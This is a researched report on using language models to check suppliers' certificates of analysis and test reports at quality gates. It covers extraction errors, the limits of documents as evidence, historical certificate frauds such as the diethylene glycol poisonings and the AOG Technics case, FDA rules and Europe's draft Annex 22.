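# Using language models to check lab reports and certificates: false approvals and how to prevent them

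## What a document gate does and what a certificate can prove

When a factory buys a chemical, a steel plate or a set of weights, the goods usually come with a document that records what somebody measured and whether the result met a requirement. In this report, a certificate is any document, including a laboratory report, in which an issuer states test results or conformity for a product, lot, part or instrument. The issuer is the laboratory, manufacturer or other body that the document names as its source. Suppliers to drug makers routinely provide certificates, according to the trade-journal article *Certificates of Analysis* (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2018), which warns against taking them at face value.

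A gate is the point at which a company approves, holds or rejects a material, part or supplier. At many gates, a person reads the certificate, looks up what the company requires, and decides. Software firms now sell systems in which a large language model reads the certificate, and some of these systems can also grant approval automatically.

Suppose a buyer plans to make cough medicine with a drum of glycerin, a sweet, syrupy liquid. The certificate reports 0.02% diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, against a limit of 0.10%. *Testing of Glycerin, Propylene Glycol, Maltitol Solution, Hydrogenated Starch Hydrolysate, Sorbitol Solution* (2023), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives 0.10% as the safety limit for each of diethylene glycol and the related poison ethylene glycol. The FDA takes that figure from the United States Pharmacopeia, the compendium of official standards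 for medicines and their ingredients. It issued the guidance after a long series of fatal poisonings in which medicine makers had relied on their suppliers' certificates.

### From file to approval

The glycerin certificate reaches the buyer as a file. SAP's *Increase efficiency with AI-powered, automated certificate verification*, the page for a partner product that works with SAP's business software, lists e-mail, a document management system and manual upload as the ways certificates can enter the system. The file may be a PDF containing text or a photograph of a faxed page.

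Before a language model can use the file, the ingestion layer (the software between the inbox and the model) must convert it into text or images. For a scan, this often means optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of letters into characters. The model works from this output, which can differ from what a person sees when opening the same file.

The next step is extraction, in which the model turns the content into named fields. For the drum, these would be a lot number, a test (diethylene glycol), a value (0.02), a unit (percent) and a limit (not more than 0.10). Language models appeal here largely because suppliers' certificates vary in layout and language. Zifo (2026), an informatics company, describes a product that combines OCR with a language model and maps many manufacturers' formats into one data model for the buyer's laboratory system. An extracted field that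 differs from what is on the page is a reading error.

The software then has to find the right specification, the buyer's written list of requirements for the material, and compare the fields with it. SAP's page describes AI matching of certificates to specifications on data such as the product description, and the user can change the match. A wrong match does as much harm as a misread digit, because the gate would then check the glycerin against another product's limits. It also matters whose limit the software uses. If a certificate prints a result of 0.6% beside a limit of 1.0%, a gate that uses the printed limit will pass the result even if the buyer's limit is stricter.

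The trailing zero in a limit of "0.10%" can change whether a result passes. USP, which publishes the pharmacopoeia, quotes a rule in its *FAQs* that an analyst rounds a result to the number of decimal places in the limit. A result of 0.104% rounds to 0.10%, so it conforms to a limit of 0.10%. But if software stores that limit as 0.1 and then applies the rule, it would round a result of 0.14% to 0.1% and pass a drum that should fail.

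Last, the gate approves the drum, holds it until someone has investigated, or rejects it. Once the drum is approved, the glycerin moves from quarantine into production. In a US drug factory, FDA explains, a quality unit is responsible for approving or rejecting an incoming lot, whatever software that unit uses.

### Kinds of certificate and their issuers

The glycerin comes with a certificate of analysis, which lists the measured values of one batch against its specification. The World Health Organization (WHO) template, *Model certificate of analysis* (2018), has fields for the issuing laboratory, the batch number, the original manufacturer, the test methods, the limits, the results, a conclusion on compliance, and the date and signature of the person who approved it. WHO wrote it mainly for quality control laboratories that are independent of manufacturers, but manufacturers, repackers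 and traders also issue certificates. Because repackers and traders may not have tested anything, WHO says their new certificates should name the laboratory that did the tests and the original manufacturer, and have a copy of the manufacturer's own certificate attached. European manufacturing rules require an authentic certificate for each batch of an active drug ingredient, according to *GMP Requirements for Certificates of Analysis (CoA)*.

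Metal products come with a material test certificate, sometimes called a mill certificate. The European standard EN 10204 defines several types, including 3.1 and 3.2, which differ in who vouches for the metal. The manufacturer alone issues a type 3.1 certificate, which LRQA describes as supported by the manufacturer's test results and validated by an inspection representative from outside the manufacturing department. A type 3.2 certificate also needs a second party, either the purchaser's representative or an inspector designated by official regulations. According to LRQA's *Understanding EN 10204* (2023), a surveyor visits the works, identifies the material, witnesses the tests and stamps the metal. (LRQA sells these inspections, so it has an interest in recommending them.) The guide also covers metal bought from a stockist, an intermediate dealer who has not changed the material. An inspector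 can verify such metal to what the trade calls the "intent of" type 3.2, which represents a different amount of evidence from a true type 3.2 certificate and may not be presented as one.

A calibration laboratory issues a calibration certificate for an instrument or a measurement standard, such as the balance on which a chemist weighs the glycerin sample. *Recommended Standard Operating Procedure for Calibration Certificate Preparation* (2019), from NIST, the US national measurement institute, requires an unambiguous identification of the item, the results with their uncertainty, and a statement that the results relate only to the items that the laboratory calibrated or sampled. Its specimen certificate is for a kit of twenty-one weights with a serial number, and lists fingerprints and dents under the condition of the weights. A calibration certificate describes an item at the time of calibration,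 so it can't show whether somebody dropped a weight the following week.

Safety data sheets often come in the same bundle of files. *Hazard Communication Safety Data Sheets* (2024), from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, explains that chemical manufacturers, distributors or importers must provide one for each hazardous chemical, under sixteen standard headings that include identification, first aid, storage and toxicology. The sheet describes the substance in general and reports no test of the specific lot supplied, but a model might extract its chemical names, properties and any concentration ranges as though they were results. A gate has to recognise safety data sheets so that it doesn't count them as certificates.

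### Four questions

Whatever the kind of certificate, an approval on the strength of it depends on the answers to four separate questions:

1. Did the model read the page correctly?
2. Did the named issuer produce the certificate?
3. Does the certificate cover this lot?
4. Are its claims true?

A reader needs only the page to check whether the model read it correctly. The reader compares the extracted value, lot number, unit and limit with the printed ones. If the extracted and printed values are both 0.02%, for example, the model read the value correctly.

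To learn whether the named issuer produced the glycerin certificate, the buyer has to ask the issuer or consult a record that the sender does not control. WHO lets the issuing laboratory choose a certificate's format and organisation and use its own letterhead and logo, so a gate has no official layout to compare the certificate with. A letterhead is also as easy to copy as a number, and even a genuine one may not always identify the source. In the poisoning cases, FDA found that the medicine maker's certificate was often a copy on the distributor's letterhead, which did not readily show where the glycerin had come from.

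Checking that a certificate covers a particular lot requires information from both the certificate and the drum. The batch number on the certificate should match the one on the label, and software can compare them once somebody has read the label. Legitimate certificates can complicate the comparison, because WHO's template allows for both the original manufacturer's batch number and that of a repacker or trader. The label itself may also be wrong. Steel is easier to trace because the manufacturer normally stamps or etches a reference into the metal, such as the heat number of the melt, which an inspector can follow back to the chemical analysis. A liquid such as glycerin can't be marked this way, and a lot may not be uniform. FDA has seen contamination vary widely between containers, so a correct result for one drum may be badly wrong for the next. For that reason, FDA recommends sampling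 every container of a high-risk ingredient.

A certificate's claims can still be false when the model has read the page correctly, the issuer confirms that it produced the certificate, and the batch number matches. The laboratory may have skipped the test and typed in a plausible figure, or it may have honestly measured a clean sample that never came out of the drum. NIST's procedure for calibration laboratories includes a related limit. It makes the laboratory responsible for all the information on its certificate except what the customer supplied. If the customer took the sample, the certificate must state that the results apply to the sample as received.

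A certificate can also be accurate but misleading. The pharmacopoeia's identity test for glycerin has three parts. One uses infrared absorption, which identifies glycerin but, according to FDA, is unsuitable for detecting or measuring diethylene glycol, a poison. "Identification (infrared): conforms" may therefore be accurate even when the glycerin contains diethylene glycol. Another part uses gas chromatography, which separates the components of a mixture and can measure diethylene glycol down to the limit. At FDA's request, USP put the diethylene glycol limit test in the identification section, so a full identity test now includes it. A buyer who sees "identification" on a certificate still needs to know which parts the laboratory ran.

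The same division of responsibility applies to calibration. A calibration laboratory may claim that its result is traceable, meaning that it is linked to a reference standard by a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations. *Metrological Traceability*, by Possolo, Bruce and Watters, sets out NIST's policy that the provider of the result is responsible for supporting this claim and the user is responsible for assessing whether it is valid. Under the same policy, traceability alone does not guarantee that a result is fit for its purpose, so the buyer needs to do more than read the document.

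Extraction can establish what is written on a certificate, but not whether the certificate describes the drum it came with. Suppose two drums have the same lot number. A laboratory tested the first and found 0.02%. A fraudster filled the second with something else and sent it with a perfect copy of the first drum's certificate. The two files are identical, so a model reading them has no information that could distinguish the tested drum from the untested one. A better model would make fewer reading errors, but it would have the same problem.

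Many false certificates have visible faults, such as a signature dated before the test or five lots in a row with the same result to the last decimal. A model can notice these faults, which count against a certificate, so it is worth having it look. But finding none doesn't show that a certificate is genuine, because a careful forgery would have none either.

### False approvals, false holds and the miss rate

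A false certificate makes untrue claims about the goods, whether because somebody forged it, altered it, issued it without testing or attached it to the wrong lot. A false approval occurs when the gate approves something it should have held or rejected. For example, if a drum contains 8% diethylene glycol but its certificate gives 0.02%, and the gate releases the drum to production, that is a false approval even if the gate read the certificate correctly.

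A false approval can also follow from an accurate certificate. For example, the certificate may list 0.15%, which is over the limit, and the model may misread it as 0.015%. A certificate can also be false even though the glycerin is pure. If nobody tested the glycerin, the certificate reports a measurement that nobody made, and the gate should still have held the drum. One pure drum is no reason to trust the next certificate from the same supplier.

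A false hold is the opposite mistake, a hold on something that deserved approval. For example, a certificate might give a result as "not detected", and software that accepts only numbers might hold a good drum. Someone then has to investigate, and the buyer loses time. For a medicine ingredient, a false hold is less harmful than a false approval, but people will soon stop using a gate that holds half of what it checks.

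The miss rate is the share of false certificates that the gate approves. If ten false glycerin certificates arrive and the gate approves nine, the miss rate is 90%, regardless of how many true certificates the gate handles correctly. Extraction accuracy is a separate measure. A gate that only extracts values and compares them with a specification could read every page perfectly and still approve every false certificate that meets the specification on paper, so a forger would only need to type a number no higher than 0.10.

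### Systems on sale

Companies already sell document gates. SAP says its partner product extracts data from certificates of analysis, conformity and sterilisation, compares them with specifications and lets the user concentrate on exceptions. It claims this will cut typical processing time by 95% or more and release goods from quality stock faster. If the only exceptions are certificates that fail this comparison, the product would not flag a false certificate with a value inside the limit. Users would then concentrate on certificates that look wrong, which are unlikely to include a competent forgery.

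TraceGains, a supplier-compliance software company, lets customers review the extracted data before approval "or enable full automation", according to its product page *Intelligent Document Processing*. Zifo keeps a person in the process and provides a spreadsheet-like view that highlights specification limits. A reviewer can use this view to catch reading errors if the original page is at hand, but could not tell from the view alone whether the issuer ever saw the glycerin.

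The most explicit design is a public template for n8n, a workflow-automation platform. The template, *Automate pharmaceutical COA verification & vendor scoring with AI document analysis*, has twelve steps, and on the approval path none involves a person until the approval has been issued. An upload triggers the workflow, and a model parses the certificate. The software then compares the results with specifications, calculates a weighted score from the test results and the vendor's history, and approves or rejects the material. If it approves, the workflow generates a digital approval certificate, then updates the vendor database and e-mails the quality and production teams. Users can also connect the workflow to the company's planning system to release the material directly.

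Two features of this template matter for the drum of glycerin: the weighted score and the new certificate. The score makes sense for ranking vendors, but if approval depended on it alone, good results for colour and water content could offset a bad result for poison. Under the US rules that FDA cites, a lot that fails its written specifications must not go into a drug. The template describes the new certificate as including digital signatures, and someone who receives it later may reasonably take it for evidence about the material. But it rests entirely on the supplier's document, so the buyer's own system could turn a false claim in a doubtful scan into a signed approval.

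We don't know how many companies run gates like these, or how many of those have switched off human review. The accounts above come from sellers and a template's publisher, who all have reason to make the practice sound effective. Product pages and templates are evidence that a feature is on offer or that somebody built a workflow, but not of how many drums a factory has released based on the output. The benefits the sellers advertise are mostly hours saved and transcription errors avoided. Measuring a gate's miss rate would require sending false certificates through it and counting the approvals.

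## How false certificates have passed human checks

People were approving goods on false certificates long before software could read one. Courts, regulators and a public inquiry have since pieced together how some of those approvals happened. False certificates come in five kinds:

- forged outright, with no genuine document behind them
- genuine, but altered after the issuer produced them
- issued by a real laboratory that did not do the test or changed the result
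- genuine, but belonging to another lot or product
- copied along a chain of traders until the original issuer is lost

Some frauds belong to more than one kind. The distinction is useful mainly because it affects whether anyone still has the true result. The issuer of an altered certificate may still have the original, but if a laboratory invented its results, there may be no true result anywhere.

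### Forged outright

Wang Guiping, a tailor in eastern China who became a chemicals trader, forged licences and laboratory reports to sell cheap industrial syrup as pharmaceutical syrup, according to a New York Times investigation (Bogdanich and Hooker, 2007). He had tested a first batch by swallowing some. The drug maker Qiqihar No. 2 Pharmaceutical found him through an industry website and began using his syrup in early 2005.

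He then looked for something cheaper and found diethylene glycol in a chemistry book. It cost 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a ton, compared with 15,000 for pharmaceutical-grade syrup. He did not taste this batch. The factory used it in five products. One was a gall bladder drug that a hospital in Guangzhou began giving patients in April 2006. Within a month or so, at least 18 people had died after taking it, though some had already been quite ill. The factory had accepted his papers for more than a year, and he was caught only because patients died.

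Even a perfect reader could have caught Wang only if Wang had made a careless mistake in the documents. Comparing the report with the licence would not have helped, because Wang had forged both.

### Genuine but altered

Aircraft parts come with an authorised release certificate, which certifies that they are airworthy. Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, who ran the parts trader AOG Technics, altered genuine release certificates on his computer. From January 2019 to July 2023, his company sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged certificates, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Most were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine. According to Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case*, many of the parts were second-hand, and the documents gave them a false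 origin and status.

Airlines, repair companies and other parts suppliers bought from Zamora. He gave them plenty of supporting paperwork, including false shipping memos indicating that AOG had bought directly from manufacturers such as Safran. He also invented sales managers and quality managers and put their names on e-mails and documents. A customer who checked these papers against each other would have been relying on information Zamora had made up.

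The fraud ended after an airline asked Safran whether a part was authentic, and Safran identified the certificate as a fake. The trade site Airline Routes & Ground Services credits an engineer at the Portuguese airline TAP. The engineer may have noticed something wrong on the page, but the Serious Fraud Office does not explain why the airline asked. A perfect reader could have become suspicious if Zamora's editing left traces, but confirming the forgery required asking the company named on the certificate.

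British and European regulators issued safety notices on 4 August 2023, and airlines grounded planes. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *AOG Technics Ltd*, prosecutors charged Zamora with fraudulent trading on 28 May 2025, he pleaded guilty on 1 December, and the court sentenced him on 23 February 2026 to four years and eight months in prison. The authorities were still pursuing the proceeds of the crime. The parts were worth £6.9 million, and the authorities put the losses to airlines and manufacturers at more than £39.3 million.

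In South Korea, somebody altered a test result for nuclear reactor control cables before it reached the buyer. These cables carry signals to safety systems in an accident. A Korean testing institute had asked a Canadian one to do part of the testing. World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors* quotes an interview in which the head of South Korea's nuclear regulator said the Canadian institute had reported that some of the cable parts failed, and an employee of the Korean institute changed the result. Builders had used about five kilometres of the cable in each of six reactors, according to Kim (2013).

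Bellona's *South Korea nuke plant operator honcho steps down* (2013) reports that the cables had been in use since December 2011 and failed nine of twelve tests for a loss-of-coolant accident. An anonymous tip in 2013 led to the investigation, and in May the regulator ordered reactors offline. The altered report showed a pass, so to find the contradiction, the buyer would have had to request the Canadian institute's own result directly.

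Some of the people who handled such reports may have known they were false. WISE International (2017), an anti-nuclear group that quotes the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, reports that investigators eventually counted 2,114 falsified test reports across the Korean nuclear industry and that prosecutors indicted about 100 people. Reading certificates more carefully would not stop a reviewer from approving one they already know is false.

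### Real laboratories, false results

Sapa Profiles, an aluminium manufacturer in Oregon, ran real tensile tests in its laboratory, using a machine that slowly stretches a metal sample until it breaks and measures the force. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*, a plant manager led a scheme from about 1996 to 2006 to alter failing results by hand, and staff typed the altered figures onto certificates. Customers received only the typed certificates, so they had no handwritten changes to examine.

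In a second scheme, which overlapped with the first, laboratory supervisor Dennis Balius led employees in altering results in the company's computers from about 2002 to September 2015. He also told employees to run the testing machines too fast or cut the samples incorrectly. These faulty tests are especially hard to detect from documents, because the machine's record can match the certificate even when the test is worthless. The company wanted to avoid scrapping metal, and employees' bonuses depended partly on production.

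Sapa gave hundreds of customers thousands of false certifications for its aluminium over 19 years. One customer was Orbital Sciences, which built the Taurus XL rocket. The rocket's fairing, a clamshell cover on its nose, had to open in flight to release a satellite. It failed to open in 2009, when NASA lost its Orbiting Carbon Observatory, and again in 2011, when NASA lost Glory, another science satellite. The first public summaries of the failures gave no technical root cause. Years of further investigation led NASA to Sapa's aluminium in the joint that should have released the fairing, and to the falsified tests.

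NASA blames Sapa's metal for both failures and puts the loss at more than $700 million. Sapa disputes this, and the civil settlement did not determine liability, although the company admitted falsifying the certificates. In 2019 it agreed to pay $46 million and plead guilty to mail fraud. Balius had already pleaded guilty and received three years in prison. Jim Norman, NASA's director for launch services, said NASA relied on the certificates because it can't retest every component and pays suppliers to test and certify some of them.

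Sapa had a motive to pass the metal it was certifying because it was its own, but independent laboratories have also supplied bad data. Medical device makers hire outside laboratories to test whether a device's materials irritate skin, damage tissue or poison animals, and they send the reports to FDA when they seek permission to sell the device. FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* lists three Chinese laboratories whose study data the agency now rejects in full because it determined that each had copied results or created falsified or otherwise invalid data. The agency's findings are not criminal convictions.

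At one of the three, Mid-Link in Tianjin, records showed many animals in the same study gaining exactly 0.5 gram between weighings. According to FDA's warning letter *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024), the laboratory's president and a study director agreed, when inspectors asked, that such uniform gains were impossible. The study director explained that technicians who could not get a stable reading had taken the previous day's weight and added something to it. The invented weights went into the final study report. A perfect reader who knew how animals grow could have noticed them from the individual weights alone.

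Other signs were visible only to someone who had several reports. FDA (2025) found that Mid-Link had reported identical sets of guinea pig weights for different groups on different dates. Each set might look ordinary alone. The agency could compare them because it receives reports from many device makers, whereas a maker that had commissioned one study would have had only one set.

FDA (2026) reports the same problem in several kinds of study at CCIC Huatongwei, a laboratory in Suzhou. Studies of different device components had identical tissue findings, and guinea pigs' weights rose in nearly straight lines. Handwritten observation sheets had identical slash marks and signatures from week to week, apparently photocopied with a new week number and date. Someone could have noticed the repeated slashes in the raw sheets for a single study, but not in a one-page summary.

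The laboratory did not deny that the data were anomalous. It blamed inadequate training, among other things, and argued that animals raised in similar conditions may have similar weights. FDA did not accept that this explained identical values. Some of the documents the laboratory sent in its defence came from SDWH, one of the other two laboratories whose data FDA was already rejecting. FDA concluded that the photocopying had gone on for multiple years and involved multiple members of staff.

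### Genuine, but for another product

In the fourth kind of fraud, a sound document accompanies the wrong goods. Copying one study's results into another study's report comes close to this. The cladding on Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats that burned in June 2017, is a well-documented case, though it fits only partly. The certificate named the right product but relied on fire ratings from other versions of it.

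The panels were Reynobond 55 PE, made by Arconic. They came either as flat panels fixed with rivets or as cassettes, which a fabricator folded into shape and which hung on hidden rails. Grenfell Tower had cassettes. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the British Board of Agrément, which certifies construction products, issued certificate 08/4510 for the panels on 14 January 2008, and that Arconic used it to market them in Britain until after the fire.

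Builders of high-rises could rely on either of two fire ratings, the European class B or the British Class 0. Only the riveted panel had obtained class B, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap*, and Arconic supported its claim to Class 0 with a test on a fire-retardant version. Yet the certificate appeared to cover all forms of the product, and it included a diagram of both the riveted and cassette fixings. Arconic also did not give the Board a bad test result for the cassette, known as Test 5B. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 24* reports that Arconic's contract required it to supply all test data.

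In January 2014, after further tests, Arconic graded both forms of the panel E and told its sales teams to stop using the B grade from February. On 23 April it still sent the certificate to Harley, the company that installed the panels, and the refurbishment team relied on it. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* reports that the British salesperson did not mention the new grade.

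A perfect reader could have noticed that the certificate was six years old and asked which form of panel the laboratory had burned, but could not have learned about Test 5B or the new grade from the certificate itself. Asking the issuer might not have helped either. The Board was a genuine issuer and the certificate was genuine, but the Board did not know the truth about the product. When it reviewed the certificate in 2014, it had spent 16 months trying to get current data from Arconic, and it relied on the company's website instead.

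The fire happened more than nine years after the Board issued the certificate, and the inquiry that followed brought all this out. CBS News reported the inquiry's conclusion that Arconic had deliberately concealed the extent of the danger from the market. Arconic's witness, Mr Schmidt, had told the inquiry that "deliberate" was too strong a word for withholding Test 5B, but he accepted that presenting only the riveted test could be seen as a misleading half-truth.

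### Copied until the issuer is lost

In 2003 the Taixing Glycerine Factory in China sold 46 barrels of syrup with a certificate of analysis that listed the contents as 99.5% pure glycerin. The barrels contained diethylene glycol. Bogdanich and Hooker traced the barrels and the certificate through a series of traders. Fortune Way, a state-owned trading company in Beijing, translated the certificate into English and replaced the factory's name at the top with its own. Rasfer, a company in Barcelona, copied the analysis and added its own logo. It then sold the barrels to Medicom, a broker in Panama, which sold them to the Panamanian government. When the reporters wrote in 2007, nobody had publicly disclosed whether the factory had ever run the test.

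The syrup reached Barcelona in September 2003 and then sat in Panama for more than two years. During that time, according to officials, Medicom improperly changed the expiry date. In 2006 a government laboratory mixed the syrup into 260,000 bottles of cold medicine. None of the three trading companies had tested the syrup, and the laboratory did not detect the poison.

In September, doctors at a public hospital in Panama City noticed patients with paralysis who could not urinate. Néstor Sosa, an infectious disease specialist, traced the illness to cough syrup after one patient developed it inside the hospital. On 11 October an American government laboratory reported diethylene glycol in the syrup. By May 2007 families had reported 365 deaths, of which investigators had confirmed 100. The certificate had passed for about three years. Medical Xpress (2009) reported that prosecutors were still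 awaiting test results for thousands of bottles and that a director of Medicom had spent a year in detention pending the investigation. Medicom's lawyer had said that somebody tricked the company and that it acted in good faith.

Even a perfect reader would have found nothing wrong with 99.5%, a believable purity for glycerin, but could have noticed that the manufacturer's name was missing. The omission mattered because anyone with the name could have discovered, as the reporters did, that the factory was not certified to make pharmaceutical ingredients.

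A missing manufacturer's name does not prove fraud. Traders often remove a supplier's name so that the customer can't go directly to the supplier next time. An FDA investigator heard one trader call this "neutralization" while tracing an earlier shipment, which killed at least 88 children in Haiti in 1996. Treating every certificate without a manufacturer's name as a forgery would mean accusing some honest traders, but it would still be right to hold the goods until someone finds out who made them.

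Another clue in Panama's papers was that nearly all the shipping documents called the product "TD" glycerin. Spanish authorities thought the letters stood for a manufacturing process, and Chinese inspectors thought they meant a secret formula. A former salesman at the factory told the reporters that they stood for *tidai*, the Chinese word for "substitute". A perfect reader would have copied the letters correctly and could have asked what they meant, but would have needed an answer from somebody at the factory.

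### Would a language model's mistake come to light?

Most of these frauds came to light through deaths, failed rockets, a fire or a tip-off, and almost none through a close reading of a single certificate. FDA did find fabricated data by reading, but largely by comparing many reports. Human readers may catch other false certificates, but when a clerk spots a crude forgery and sends the drum back, there is usually no trial or inquiry, so the famous cases tend to be the ones that got past the clerk. We can learn from them how a false certificate passes, but not what share of false certificates people catch.

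None of these accounts mentions a language model, and most of the approvals happened before companies could buy one for this work. A false approval by a model could easily stay out of public view, because someone would first have to discover that the certificate was false. That took about three years in Panama and much longer at Sapa. Many false certificates may never cause visible harm. Untested glycerin, for example, is sometimes pure.

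Even when a fraud is discovered, investigators have more reason to ask who made the false document than how the buyer read it. The Serious Fraud Office explains how Zamora produced his certificates but not how his customers checked them. If a customer had used a model, the only evidence might be in the customer's own logs, and only if they recorded that the model had extracted the values and whether a person had opened the file. If a log contained only "approved" and an employee's name, the approval would look like a human one.

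The buyer also has little to gain from publicity. Unless a law or contract requires disclosure, it can return the goods, drop the supplier and correct the software without telling anyone outside the company. Anyone who did report the case might well describe it as supplier fraud and not mention the software that approved the certificate.

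## Deciding what a certificate may settle

Before choosing a model, a buyer has to decide which claims the company will accept on paper. That means going through the certificate claim by claim, because the same page may give both the colour of the glycerin and the amount of poison in it. For each claim, the buyer has three options:

- accept the certificate's figure
- accept it only after an outside check, which compares the claim with a source that the sender does not control
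- run its own test, whatever the certificate gives

The drum goes to production only when every claim has passed in the way the buyer chose for it. If a company skips this choice, a gate that only compares extracted values with limits will by default treat the certificate as enough evidence for every claim.

### How much to demand of each claim

What a certificate may settle depends on how much harm a false claim could do, whether the sender has a reason to lie, whether anyone would notice the error later, and whether the buyer could still undo it.

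Errors on some lines of a certificate can do far more harm than errors on other lines of the same certificate. A wrong figure for diethylene glycol in a cough syrup may kill people, whereas a wrong entry for colour may only mean that the syrup looks slightly yellow.

A sender's motive to lie usually comes from the higher price the goods would fetch if the claim were true. Wang Guiping gained by passing off diethylene glycol as more expensive pharmaceutical syrup. Few sellers gain as much from misreporting a colour. But a buyer should check a claim that would be dangerous if false even when the sender seems honest, because an honest trader can pass on somebody else's false certificate.

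Some errors are noticed later anyway. A brittle steel plate may crack when a workshop bends it, and a drug factory may notice a weak ingredient when it tests the finished medicine. But a later test helps only if somebody does it. FDA's *CDL Services, Inc. DBA Technichem* (2025), a warning letter to a Californian maker of hand sanitiser, states that the firm had tested no finished products for over a year. The firm itself said that the data it had shown inspectors came from "simulated results".

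A company might accept weaker evidence for moving a sealed drum of glycerin between warehouses than for pouring the glycerin into a mixing tank. The company can send back a sealed drum, but once workers have mixed the glycerin into syrup, it has to recall bottles, and a recall can't help patients who have already drunk the syrup.

The buyer should not average these considerations into one score. If an error could kill and nobody would catch it before the medicine reached patients, the buyer should run its own test, however reliable the supplier seems. In its questions for AI experts, *Good manufacturing practice*, a workshop page from the European Medicines Agency, also singles out faults that are hard to detect and have a high impact on the patient.

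The buyer's own test is not always the best option. A laboratory can measure diethylene glycol in a sample, but it can't determine which factory made the glycerin. To check a claim about origin, or an expiry date like the one Medicom changed in Panama, the buyer has to ask somebody who knows. Other claims do little harm if false, so the buyer can accept them on the certificate alone. No company can test everything, which is the reason NASA gave for relying on its suppliers' certificates.

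### The American rule for drug ingredients

US law already settles part of this choice for drug makers. Under 21 CFR 211.84(d), they must carry out at least one test to verify the identity of each component, such as an ingredient. Each component must also meet its specifications for purity, strength and quality. Drug makers may accept the supplier's results for these properties instead of testing, but only if they have established that the supplier's analyses are reliable and recheck this at appropriate intervals.

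In *Spa De Soleil, Inc* (2026), a warning letter to another drug maker, FDA applies the rule strictly. It expects an identity test on each shipment of each lot and, for ingredients at high risk of contamination, on each container. For glycerin, it expects all three parts of the pharmacopoeia's identity test, including the limit for diethylene glycol. A firm that wants to use a supplier's other results must describe an initial validation and periodic revalidation.

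Suppose a factory receives ten drums of a glycerin lot in March and ten more of the same lot in June. It has to sample all twenty drums, and the March results don't cover the June delivery. It cannot release any drum based on the certificate's figure for diethylene glycol. It can accept the certificate's figure for water content if it has compared this supplier's earlier results with its own tests recently enough. If the supplier is new, the factory has no such comparison and has to measure the water content itself.

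A gate therefore needs the date when the buyer last validated the supplier's results. No model can extract that date from the certificate, because it exists only in the buyer's own records. Those records also have to identify the manufacturer, because a trader who has delivered good glycerin from one factory for years may switch to another without changing the letterhead. When FDA asks firms to evaluate the reliability of certificates, it asks for results for each component manufacturer.

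A separate part of the same rule requires a drug maker to have microbiological tests done before it uses any lot of a component that is liable to objectionable contamination.

The American rule for food importers relies more on the supplier. Under 21 CFR 1.506, part of the Foreign Supplier Verification Program, an importer chooses how to verify that its supplier controls the hazards in a food. It may arrange on-site audits, test samples or review the supplier's safety records. If a hazard could cause serious illness or death and the supplier is responsible for controlling it, the importer normally needs an on-site audit before the first import and at least once a year afterwards. It can use another method if it documents why that method gives enough assurance.

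An audit can reveal that a supplier has no working laboratory, but it doesn't show what is in a drum that arrives eight months later. The drug rule requires an identity test for this reason, while the food rule doesn't. Approving a shipment from its documents alone could therefore be lawful for an importer of glycerin for cakes but unlawful for a maker of cough medicine.

### What FDA found at firms that relied on certificates

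Between November 2025 and July 2026, FDA sent at least six drug makers warning letters that cited inadequate identity testing of ingredients. Four of the firms had also relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' results were reliable. These were Technichem, Spa De Soleil, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (FDA, 2026) and *Active Cosmetics Manufacturing Inc* (FDA, 2026).

Spa De Soleil told the inspectors that it would run identity tests, and that it would verify suppliers' certificates before releasing raw materials. FDA called the response inadequate, partly because it lacked detail and partly because it did not address testing each container in each shipment of each lot. Software that reads certificates could help the firm verify them, but it would not resolve the complaint about testing.

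The sixth firm, in FDA's *Woodbine Products Company Inc* (2026), had used propylene glycol that was not of pharmaceutical grade. After the inspection, it tested stored samples from nine past lots for diethylene and ethylene glycol, but it had no samples left from three others. In such cases FDA wants the firm to test samples of the finished medicines instead, which costs more than testing a drum of the ingredient because it covers everything made from that drum.

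A firm can also claim to have done the tests itself. According to FDA's *Guangdong Renhe Guozhuang Biotechnology Co., Ltd* (2025), the company said it or a contract laboratory had tested every shipment of every ingredient lot. FDA asked for the data in June 2025 and received none. In November, FDA placed the company's drugs on an import alert, which lets it stop them at the border. A certificate is also a claim that somebody did a test, and most buyers approve goods without asking for the data behind it.

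Active Cosmetics used a rapid system to test its products for microbes and told FDA that the system's manufacturer had validated it. FDA replied that the firm's method did not meet minimum requirements and that the firm had to show it was suitable for its intended use. The letter concerns laboratory equipment, but a company that buys a document gate could make the same mistake by relying on the seller's accuracy figures.

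FDA's complaint in the six letters is that the firms had no way of knowing whether a supplier's certificate was false or an ingredient contained diethylene glycol. None of the letters reports a false certificate, or that FDA found diethylene glycol in an ingredient. The letters also don't show how common the practice is, since FDA chose which firms to examine and writes warning letters only about serious violations.

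### Europe's draft rule on language models

European regulators have gone further and proposed keeping language models out of such decisions altogether. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines regulators, published a draft of *Annex 22* to their rules on good manufacturing practice. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use language models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. They could use the models for other work if qualified staff were responsible for checking that the output was suitable.

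Approving glycerin for a medicine directly affects the quality of the product, so using a language model to give the approval would fall under this prohibition. It is less clear whether the prohibition applies if the model only extracts values and ordinary software decides, which the draft does not discuss. If the software can approve a drum on an extracted figure alone, a misread decimal point could release a bad drum, and an inspector could reasonably call the extraction critical. The same misreading does far less damage if the drum can't be released without the buyer's own test for poison. Sorting the claims would therefore also make a factory less dependent on the model for critical decisions.

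The draft covers only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs. Drapeau (2026) explains in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that a language model may answer the same question in two ways because it samples from a range of possible next words. But consistency would not be enough, since a model could misread a smudged digit the same way every time.

Drapeau argues that several of the draft's other controls would also be hard to meet with a language model. A manufacturer must show that nobody used its test data to train the model, but it usually can't inspect the training data of a model it rents. The model must stay under the manufacturer's change control, but an outside host may alter it without the manufacturer noticing. Explanations are also a problem, because a model asked why it gave an answer will produce more text, which may be plausible without describing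 what led to the answer.

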